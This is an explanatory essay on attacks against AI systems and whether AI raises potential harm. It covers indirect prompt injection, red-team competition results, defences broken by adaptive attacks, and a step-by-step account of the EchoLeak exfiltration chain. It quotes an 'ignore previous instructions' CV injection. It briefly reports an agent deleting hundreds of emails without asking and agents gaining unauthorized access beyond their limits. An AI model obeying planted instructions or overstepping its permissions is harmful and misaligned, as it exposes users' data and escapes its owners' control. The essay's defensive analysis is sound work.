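# Attacks on AI systems, and whether AI has raised the potential for harm above that of earlier tools

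## What it means to target an AI system, and how harm is compared

An AI system is a product or service whose behaviour depends on a trained model, such as a chatbot, a driverless car or a filter that keeps terrorist propaganda off a social network. An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it leak data, misread its surroundings or act against its owner's wishes. Criminals and spies attacked software long before any of it contained a model, so the existence of attacks on AI systems does not by itself show that AI has raised the potential for harm. That depends on whether AI systems are easier to attack than earlier software, and whether attacks that target AI systems, or use AI as a weapon, can do more harm than earlier attacks.

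### An assistant that reads email

An AI office assistant might read an employee's email, summarise it, draft replies and book meetings. At its centre is a model, a very large set of numbers (weights) arranged in layers that turn input text into new text by arithmetic. Developers start with roughly random weights and adjust them over many rounds of examples until the output is close to what they want. This process is called training. For its first stage, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after training on enough text, continues "four score and seven" with "years". A second, much smaller round of training, for instance on example conversations, turns this text predictor into something that answers questions.

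A model is only one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The office assistant is also a system. The employee types a request, and the software around the model adds the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the text of the emails. Together, these inputs make up the model's prompt.

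The tools make the assistant an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps. The model can only produce text. When a task requires the calendar, the model produces structured text that names the calendar tool. The surrounding software detects this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. The employee may see none of these steps. The assistant's permissions are the data it may read and the actions it may take.

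Now a stranger sends the employee an email with an instruction for the assistant to forward confidential mail to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the model receives the stranger's instruction along with everything else and may treat it as another request. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and they call it indirect when, as here, the attacker plants the text in material that the model reads for someone else. Aim Labs built a real attack of this type against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs that attack, in which one outside email could make the assistant leak company data without an employee clicking on anything.

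In its glossary of computer security terms, NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *vulnerability* as any weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether in a system or in the procedures and controls around it. A patch is a software change that removes such a weakness. The glossary defines the *attack surface* as the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, cause an effect in it or extract data from it.

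A traditional mail program also has an attack surface, mainly its login and the code that unpacks messages and attachments. The wording of a message doesn't threaten the program, which only displays it, although some older software did confuse text with commands. In SQL injection, for example, words typed into a web form run as a database command. With the AI assistant, the attack surface also includes every sentence of every incoming email, any web page the assistant looks up, and the data that shaped its model. A deceptive email could always mislead the person who read it, but now it can also mislead the assistant, which has its own access to the office's files.

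### Ease, damage and accidents

An AI system can be easy to attack without an attack doing much damage. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Belfer Center, 2019), Marcus Comiter proposed that anyone planning to use AI should assess ease of attack and damage separately, and gave the example of a social network's filter for extremist content. Attackers can fool the filter, but at worst they make it useless, which leaves the network no worse off than with no filter, so Comiter still thought AI suitable for the job. This assumes that the network has kept its human moderators, and Comiter wanted regular manual audits. An AI office assistant with wide permissions is the opposite case. Perhaps only one malicious email in a thousand works on it, but that one may give the attacker access to contracts and payroll.

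Attackers can also use AI themselves, without targeting the victim's AI, to write a persuasive scam or search ordinary software for flaws. Any assessment of how AI has changed the potential for harm should include these attacks, but they are not evidence of whether AI systems are fragile, and a better-protected assistant would not stop them.

Accidents need to be counted separately from attacks. In February 2026, with no attacker involved, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but lost her original instruction when she gave it access to her real one and deleted messages without asking her first. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD's monitoring entry, *Meta AI Director's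 Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails and classes the event as a malfunction.

Rescorla uses the usual labels, "safety" for misbehaviour without malice and "security" for misbehaviour that someone provokes, and traces both to the same unpredictability in the models. Accidents therefore suggest what an attacker might be able to cause. An agent that can empty an inbox by mistake, for example, can probably be made to do it deliberately, though the mistake isn't evidence that attackers do this. The distinction matters for statistics because the OECD defines an AI incident by the harm that occurred, with or without an attacker, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. A rise in incidents may therefore reflect more accidents rather than more attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues also mention recent incidents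 at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents overstepped their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. These are hard to classify because the owners of those systems would see a break-in where others would see a malfunction.

### A formula for harm

Security research usually reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is easy to measure in a laboratory, and it is only one of four quantities that decide how much harm attackers do:

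**expected harm = attempts × success rate × victims per success × loss per victim**

Attempts are counted over a fixed period, such as a year. The reach of an attack is the number of victims per success. As an invented example of how the parts interact, suppose that attackers send a group of companies 10,000 malicious emails a year. At first the emails are meant to fool employees one at a time. Later they are meant to hijack an AI assistant that each department of 40 people shares.

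| Target of the email | Attempts a year | Success rate | Victims per success | Loss per victim | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 10,000 | 2% | 1 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| A shared assistant | 10,000 | 0.5% | 40 | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |

The assistant's manufacturer could truthfully say that the assistant falls for malicious email a quarter as often as people do, even though harm has grown tenfold because each success now reaches 40 people. Sending more emails could also increase harm tenfold. If each success still cost only one person $1,000, attackers would need to send 400,000 emails to cause $2 million of harm at the lower success rate, which is a modest number if they have automated the writing.

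Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use nearly the same arithmetic, but they split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and combine victims and losses into the damage per attack. They estimate how AI changes each quantity in nine cyberattack scenarios, compared with attackers who use little or no AI. All four factors, including the success rate, contributed to the increase, and none dominated. The estimates come from experts and from language models acting as experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their result is still a good reason to distrust any argument based on the success rate alone.

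The four factors also affect one another, which is not apparent when they are simply multiplied. When a trick works, other attackers copy it, so a higher success rate this year tends to mean more attempts next year, until defenders learn to stop it.

### Compared with what?

The $2 million in the example is a gross figure, because it does not account for the attacks that AI helps defenders stop. Net harm is the difference from a world in which the same attackers and defenders had only the earlier tools. Suppose that in that world attacks of every kind cost the companies $5 million a year. With AI, better mail filters cut the cost of the older attacks to $3.5 million, but attacks through the assistant add $2 million. The total is $5.5 million, so the net harm of AI is $500,000 a year. If attacks through the assistant had cost only $1 million, AI would have saved the companies $500,000. Every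 net figure depends on an estimate, because nobody can observe the world without AI.

AI companies face the same difficulty when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. One possible baseline, in GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, is an attacker with no access to any AI model. Some companies have started to compare themselves with their competitors instead, under rules that let them relax their own precautions once a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. This makes some sense, since one more model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available to everybody, but it only helps a company decide about its own next release. If each new model raises the risk by 10 percent over the one before, five releases raise it by 61 percent, though nobody ever reports an increase above 10 percent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI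 and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this build-up, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to the boiling frog. Judging AI as a whole requires a baseline that stays fixed at the tools that came before it.

Percentages also mislead when the baselines differ. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Total harm also depends on how many people use a system. If ten times as many offices install an assistant and the harm per office halves, total harm grows fivefold even though each office is safer. Both figures are accurate, but a manufacturer will quote the harm per office and a police force will quote the total.

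Expected harm is an average, so it can obscure the possibility of a catastrophe. A thousand thefts of $1,000 total the same as one theft of $1 million, but a company may survive the smaller thefts and be ruined by the large one. The worst plausible case therefore needs its own estimate, especially where many organisations rent the same model and a single flaw might affect all of them at once, much as computer worms once spread through identical machines.

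Harm potential, the harm that attacks could be expected to cause, also differs from the harm on record. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the vulnerability behind EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US national vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft then fixed the problem and reported no known exploitation against customers, so a serious potential for harm led to no recorded harm. Counting only losses or only severity scores would misrepresent EchoLeak, the first by leaving it out and the second by treating it as a disaster.

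### Two early forecasts

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was published well before AI agents were in common use. The paper, which had 26 authors and followed a 2017 workshop in Oxford, looked about five years ahead and considered only deliberate harm. It argued that without adequate defences, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks.

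Their argument for expansion is that AI reduces the labour an attack requires. Generic phishing, the mass mailing of crude scams, is profitable despite very low success rates because it costs so little to send. Spear phishing, where the attacker researches one victim and tailors the message to them, works better but takes hours of skilled work. If the research and writing are automated, more people can mount such attacks, more often, and against victims who were not worth the trouble before. In the formula, the number of attempts and the success rate can then rise together.

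Brundage and colleagues listed voice imitation and attacks on AI systems among the new threats. They noted that one attack might make many machines fail at once if identical models controlled them. Their worst case was an attack on a server directing autonomous weapons. They also expected attacks in general to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Brundage and colleagues declined to say whether attackers or defenders would win. The properties of AI that make attacks cheap and scalable do the same for defences, and spam filters were already an example. They also thought the most massive harms were the least likely, since governments and large corporations have the most to lose and would protect themselves first. Small firms and individuals would have to wait for protection built into the products they buy. This forecast concerns who is harmed as well as how much,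 and it implies that average harm could increase while the most massive harms remained unlikely.

Comiter argued in 2019 that AI systems themselves have weaknesses that "cannot be 'fixed' or 'patched'" like ordinary programming mistakes, because they come from the way models learn. A model that recognises stop signs learns patterns from a finite set of pictures, and an attacker can alter a sign in countless ways that the pictures never included, such as by putting a few pieces of tape in the right places. Attackers can also corrupt the pictures before training, which is called poisoning. Comiter observed that flaws in computer security are typically unknown but easy to fix once found, whereas this flaw in AI is well known and has no remedy.

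Comiter's view of the remedy has held up. Microsoft could close the specific route EchoLeak used, but in July 2026 Rescorla still found no known way to secure agents completely. Rescorla described the best current practice as assuming the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

Comiter's other prediction, that simple tools would let almost anyone attack AI systems, has so far proved less accurate. He expected a repeat of what happened with deepfakes, the synthetic videos that amateurs were soon making with an app. Pustozerova and colleagues describe extensive academic research on attacks on AI but relatively few documented cases in operation, because criminals prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks optimised against a particular model. However, the studies they cite for that preference date from 2023 and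 2024, and they also report that attackers are increasingly targeting agents. An attacker may be able to hijack an office assistant with an email in plain English, without any optimisation.

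## Why AI models obey instructions planted by attackers

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models lack the boundary between instructions and data that lets programmers prevent SQL injection. Many security professionals assume that the two problems are similar and can be fixed in much the same way, an assumption David C calls dangerous.

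### The boundary in a database

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers look up their orders by surname. A carelessly written site pastes the surname between two quotation marks in an SQL command and sends it to the database. If a visitor types a quotation mark, it closes the quoted part early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. The visitor may then be able to list or alter every customer's orders.

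Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The site sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses the command before the surname is filled in. The site sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames on file. If a visitor types an SQL command, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds no match. This works for every possible input, including new attacks, because it doesn't depend on detecting them.

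According to David C, SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no separate input for text that it should treat only as data. Software cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The developer's standing instructions, an employee's request and a stranger's email all end up in one sequence, and the model uses the entire sequence to calculate which token should come next. Developers insert markers to show where an email begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model tend to follow text in some positions and ignore commands in others, but clever wording can overcome this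 tendency.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on automated attacks, cites research on what a model's internal numbers represent. This research found that when planted text imitates a user's style, the model represents it as the user's words, even if markers label it as a tool's output. The stronger this confusion is, the more likely the attack is to succeed.

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. A parameterised query wouldn't help here, because the model has to interpret the CV to score it, whereas a database can store a surname without interpreting it. Ten years of relevant experience should raise the score and a hidden command shouldn't, and the only way to tell them apart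 is by what they mean.

A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for attacks to succeed. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

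### Two competitions

The largest public measurements of how often such attacks work come from two competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier one, which ran for a month in March and April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules, which participants tried to make them break, for instance by getting them to disclose another patient's medical records.

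The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, on every type of misbehaviour tested. Direct attacks, in which the attacker was the user and typed to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which hid instructions in material such as log files, succeeded in 27.1%. These rates are higher than 3.4% because a session could include many attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one try per behaviour, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours. With ten tries, they produced nearly all of them on most models.

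The next competition dealt only with indirect injection and set a harder task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which agents used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most of them, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

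This time 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often when models were using office-type tools (4.8%) and least often when they were coding (2.5%).

The 27.1% of 2025 and the 3.2% of 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure counts sessions and the later one counts attempts, and the later contest usually required concealment as well. Neither figure is a forecast for real offices. Participants in the 2026 contest could read the conversation they were attacking and knew which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger sending an email would rarely know this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that consist of a single message. They didn't test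 attackers who can follow up on the agent's reply.

One unusually successful template described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel. Its 63 nearly identical versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness comes from something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. Attacks that had worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, also worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. NIST, whose AI centre helped with the analysis, also highlights this one-way pattern.

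### What repetition does to a low rate

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

At 0.5%, 100 tries succeed at least once about 39% of the time. At 8.5%, ten tries are enough for about 59%.

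Some published tests report the success rate after one try and after many, which shows how far this formula holds. Anthropic's figures for three of its models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025), VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The tests differ, so each row below only compares the formula with that test's measurement.

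| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because the 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose half of the scenarios were immune and attacks on the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time. The average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but 100 attempts would break only the vulnerable half, so the measured rate would level off at 50%. The results of the 2026 competition fit this explanation. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If those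 attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13.

Attempts can also affect one another in ways that favour the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, and several models in the competition began to fail faster after a few thousand, possibly because participants had found a template that worked and were reusing it. But repeated attempts against one target also give its owner a chance to notice. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need to refine the attack before it works.

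None of this matters much to an attacker who doesn't care which victim they compromise, because the average number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Training, filters and labels

Developers commonly defend a model against planted instructions by training it on examples of attacks, putting a filter in front of it, or labelling untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Researchers who propose such defences have often tested them against a fixed list of known attacks and reported attack success rates near zero.

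Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences in a more demanding way. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In the automated versions, a program proposes many attack texts, scores how close each one comes to working, keeps the best and asks a language model to vary them, over and over. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The results for the main defences against prompt injection were:

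| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
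| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On fixed attacks, the two labelling methods had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign a reported 2%. Filters fail for much the same reason as the models they protect. A filter is also a trained model, and an attacker can word a malicious instruction so much like routine office procedure that the filter can't flag it without also flagging a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

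These rates are for a very determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large amounts of computing power and, in the case of the filters, access to the detector's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how expensive that would be for a criminal. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the entrants in a contest of more than 500 people collectively broke every one.

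Nasr and colleagues concluded that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks fails, and that training helps only if new attacks are added throughout. OpenAI has since trained models this way on a large scale. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models while they train to resist it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. One attack it found, a passage of fake reasoning that the target treats as its own, worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

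The same model looks much weaker on a test that OpenAI did not design. The Space Lab reports that attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect injection test. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different attacks and different numbers of attempts. But they suggest that a model can become very good at resisting the opponent it trained against and still be much easier for other attackers to fool.

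One reason may be that training a model on more attacks does not always protect it better against new ones. In *PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues ran two automated attack tools against the same small model in 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Against the most effective of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed 47.5% of the time, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed 27.5%.

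The larger collection also gave the weaker agent in two of the three other comparisons, which used a second model and another training method, but the differences were only 2.5 to 5 percentage points. The test was also small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the headline result amounts to 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. The team had picked those 40 because simple attacks worked on them when the model had no protection, so both copies had improved on the original. The experiment shows that the number of attacks in a collection is a poor guide to the protection they give, but not that training on attacks is worse than no training.

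He and colleagues think the larger collection mostly repeated itself. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by rewording that trick. A model trained on the results sees thousands of examples but learns to resist only a few tricks. In another experiment, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, adding attacks built on just two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic found something similar in early versions of one of its models, which had learned to distrust instructions in the output of tools but became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in.

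Agents resisted attacks better when He and colleagues rewarded the attack tool used in training for finding new techniques. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times per task succeeded against these agents in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. Training can also make an agent less useful, because it may learn to give up whenever its data looks suspicious. With the cruder of the two standard training methods, the share of ordinary tasks one small model completed fell from 40% to about 15%. The method used by He and colleagues avoided most of this loss.

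### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

All of these defences leave the decision to a model. The alternative is to accept that the model may be fooled and use ordinary software to restrict what it can do then. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Anna the delivery address from Ben's latest email. In CaMeL, one model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to Anna. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before any tool runs, the software checks that record against fixed rules, such as a ban on sending text from a confidential file to an outsider. If Ben's email contains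 a hidden instruction to forward the payroll, the instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email.

This comes close to a parameterised query, because the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives and the text can only fill a slot. The text can still be false, so whoever wrote Ben's email can still make the assistant send Anna the wrong address. CaMeL-style designs protect actions much better than judgements, so they help even less in the recruiter's case. The system's only output there is a score that has to depend on the CV, and the candidate only wants to distort that score.

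They also restrict what an agent can do. For example, the design forbids an assistant from following an employee's instruction to "do whatever Ben asks in his email." Somebody also has to write rules that are strict enough to provide protection without blocking too much ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers the design well suited to companies that can't retrain a model themselves, but finds a weakness in its use of a restricted form of the Python language, because some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

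David C also recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. Google's office software combines fixed rules about which tools may follow one another, requests for the user's confirmation, trained detectors and training of the Gemini model itself (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each defence contributes.

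Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or designs like it, so their success rates above 90% don't apply to them. To get past CaMeL, an attacker would have to find a gap in its rules or software. That is the older kind of security problem, and programmers can repair the gap once they know about it.

### Is the flaw permanent?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Gavish writes that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. But measured success rates have fallen quickly. On Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5, released about two months later. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without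 added safeguards. With a filter on incoming text and a second check on risky actions, they failed in all 129 scenarios.

Gray Swan published a comparison of newer models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against one version in 2.3% of cases and the other in 2.5%, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another downloadable model, failed 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026). A company's choice of model can therefore change how often these attacks succeed by a factor of about forty.

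The lowest figures probably understate how vulnerable the models are. The Opus 5 result comes from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic has warned that a model may do well on known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is encouraging, but even if 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards on. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that they used different tests, so the developers' own figures are hard to rank.

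Attacks succeed more often in tests with adaptive attackers or less familiar tasks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts by an attacker free to use any technique. It resisted in only 36% when the attacker was limited to faking turns of the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique but evidently didn't use it enough, so even an adaptive test can miss a model's greatest weakness. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, found that each of eight leading models failed in most of 147 simulated workplace attacks. They work for Alice, an AI security company, so they have an interest in alarming results, as developers do in reassuring ones.

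Frequent success by attackers is therefore not inevitable, at least against the best models. The falling rates don't refute David C's narrower claim that developers may never eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. A rate of 2.3% covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a parameterised query is safe even against untested inputs. The model still reads instructions and data as one sequence. The nearest thing to a cure so far is software outside the model that decides which actions the model's output can trigger, and it works only for tasks in which the untrusted text doesn't need to influence that decision.

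## What an attacker can do through a hijacked AI agent

Once a planted instruction gets past a model's training and filters, the agent's permissions determine how much the attacker gains. If an office assistant can only summarise the inbox, a stranger's email can distort the summary. If the assistant can also open the company's files, the attacker may reach contracts and payroll. If it can send mail, the attacker can write to customers in the employee's name. In the formula for expected harm, permissions mainly affect the loss per victim. A company can set these permissions, but the success rate depends largely on the model, which another company usually supplies.

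### Older cases of misused authority

Attackers were misusing other people's permissions long before AI agents existed. A macro, for example, is a small program inside a Word or Excel file that runs with the permissions of whoever opens the file. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. By then, criminals had been emailing malicious macros to office workers for more than two decades.

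Service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, are a less visible example. A backup program, for instance, may use one to copy every file at night. Administrators often give these accounts more access than they need, because working out the exact requirements takes time and a program with too little access fails. Anyone who takes over the program gets all of that access.

An AI agent is vulnerable because it takes in material from strangers while holding standing access to the company's systems. It is also easier to direct than a macro. The author of a macro has to specify in code which files to copy, but someone who hijacks an agent can ask for whatever looks most confidential and leave the search to the agent. Microsoft's remedy for macros, which was to block them by default in files from the internet, doesn't carry over to agents. Most documents work without macros, but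 an assistant that ignored all outside text couldn't summarise an inbox.

Ordinary access controls help only partly because they check who is making a request, and a hijacked assistant that opens the payroll file is using its own valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

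### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker could steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses the untrusted content to give the agent instructions to send the private data out, so the theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

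One tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector let an agent open the user's private projects, publish proposed changes, and read problem reports, which anyone can file on a public project. A stranger could therefore plant an instruction in a problem report and have the agent publish private code.

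Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bases a design rule on a similar list of three properties. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of them in any one session. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers attackers who want to delete files or move money.

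| Willison's condition | Meta's property | The office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Processes untrustworthy inputs | Reads email from strangers |
| Private data | Can access sensitive systems or private data | Opens contracts and payroll |
| A way to send data out | Can change things or communicate externally | Sends replies, books meetings |

The office assistant has all three, so its owner has to give one up. The owner could let it read mail only from known senders, but then it would miss enquiries from new customers. Without access to the company's private data, it would be nearly useless. The owner could instead let it read everything and write drafts, but have a person approve each message to anyone outside a trusted list. This keeps most of the assistant's usefulness, and Meta suggests it for a hypothetical email assistant.

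An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Anything it read online could still mislead it, but it could no longer send out the company's data.

### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has a way to send data out. Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. The attack, as described in *EchoLeak* and in SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, went as follows:

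1. The attacker emails an employee a text that looks like ordinary business, for instance about staff leave. It addresses the employee and never mentions Copilot, which got it past the trained filter that Microsoft used to detect planted instructions.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about staff leave. Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the attacker's email and adds it to the prompt alongside internal information.
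3. The model follows the planted instruction. It picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
4. The chat window tries to load the image automatically. Another safeguard blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.
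5. That service passes the request on to the attacker's server, and the stolen information arrives as part of the address.

The email also instructed Copilot not to refer to it, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Because Copilot could not send email on its own, a designer might reasonably have decided that it did not meet Willison's third condition, although Willison warns that loading an image is enough to pass data to an attacker. The attack got past one trained filter and two pieces of ordinary software, and Microsoft could repair the ordinary software. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and the attack has no known victims.

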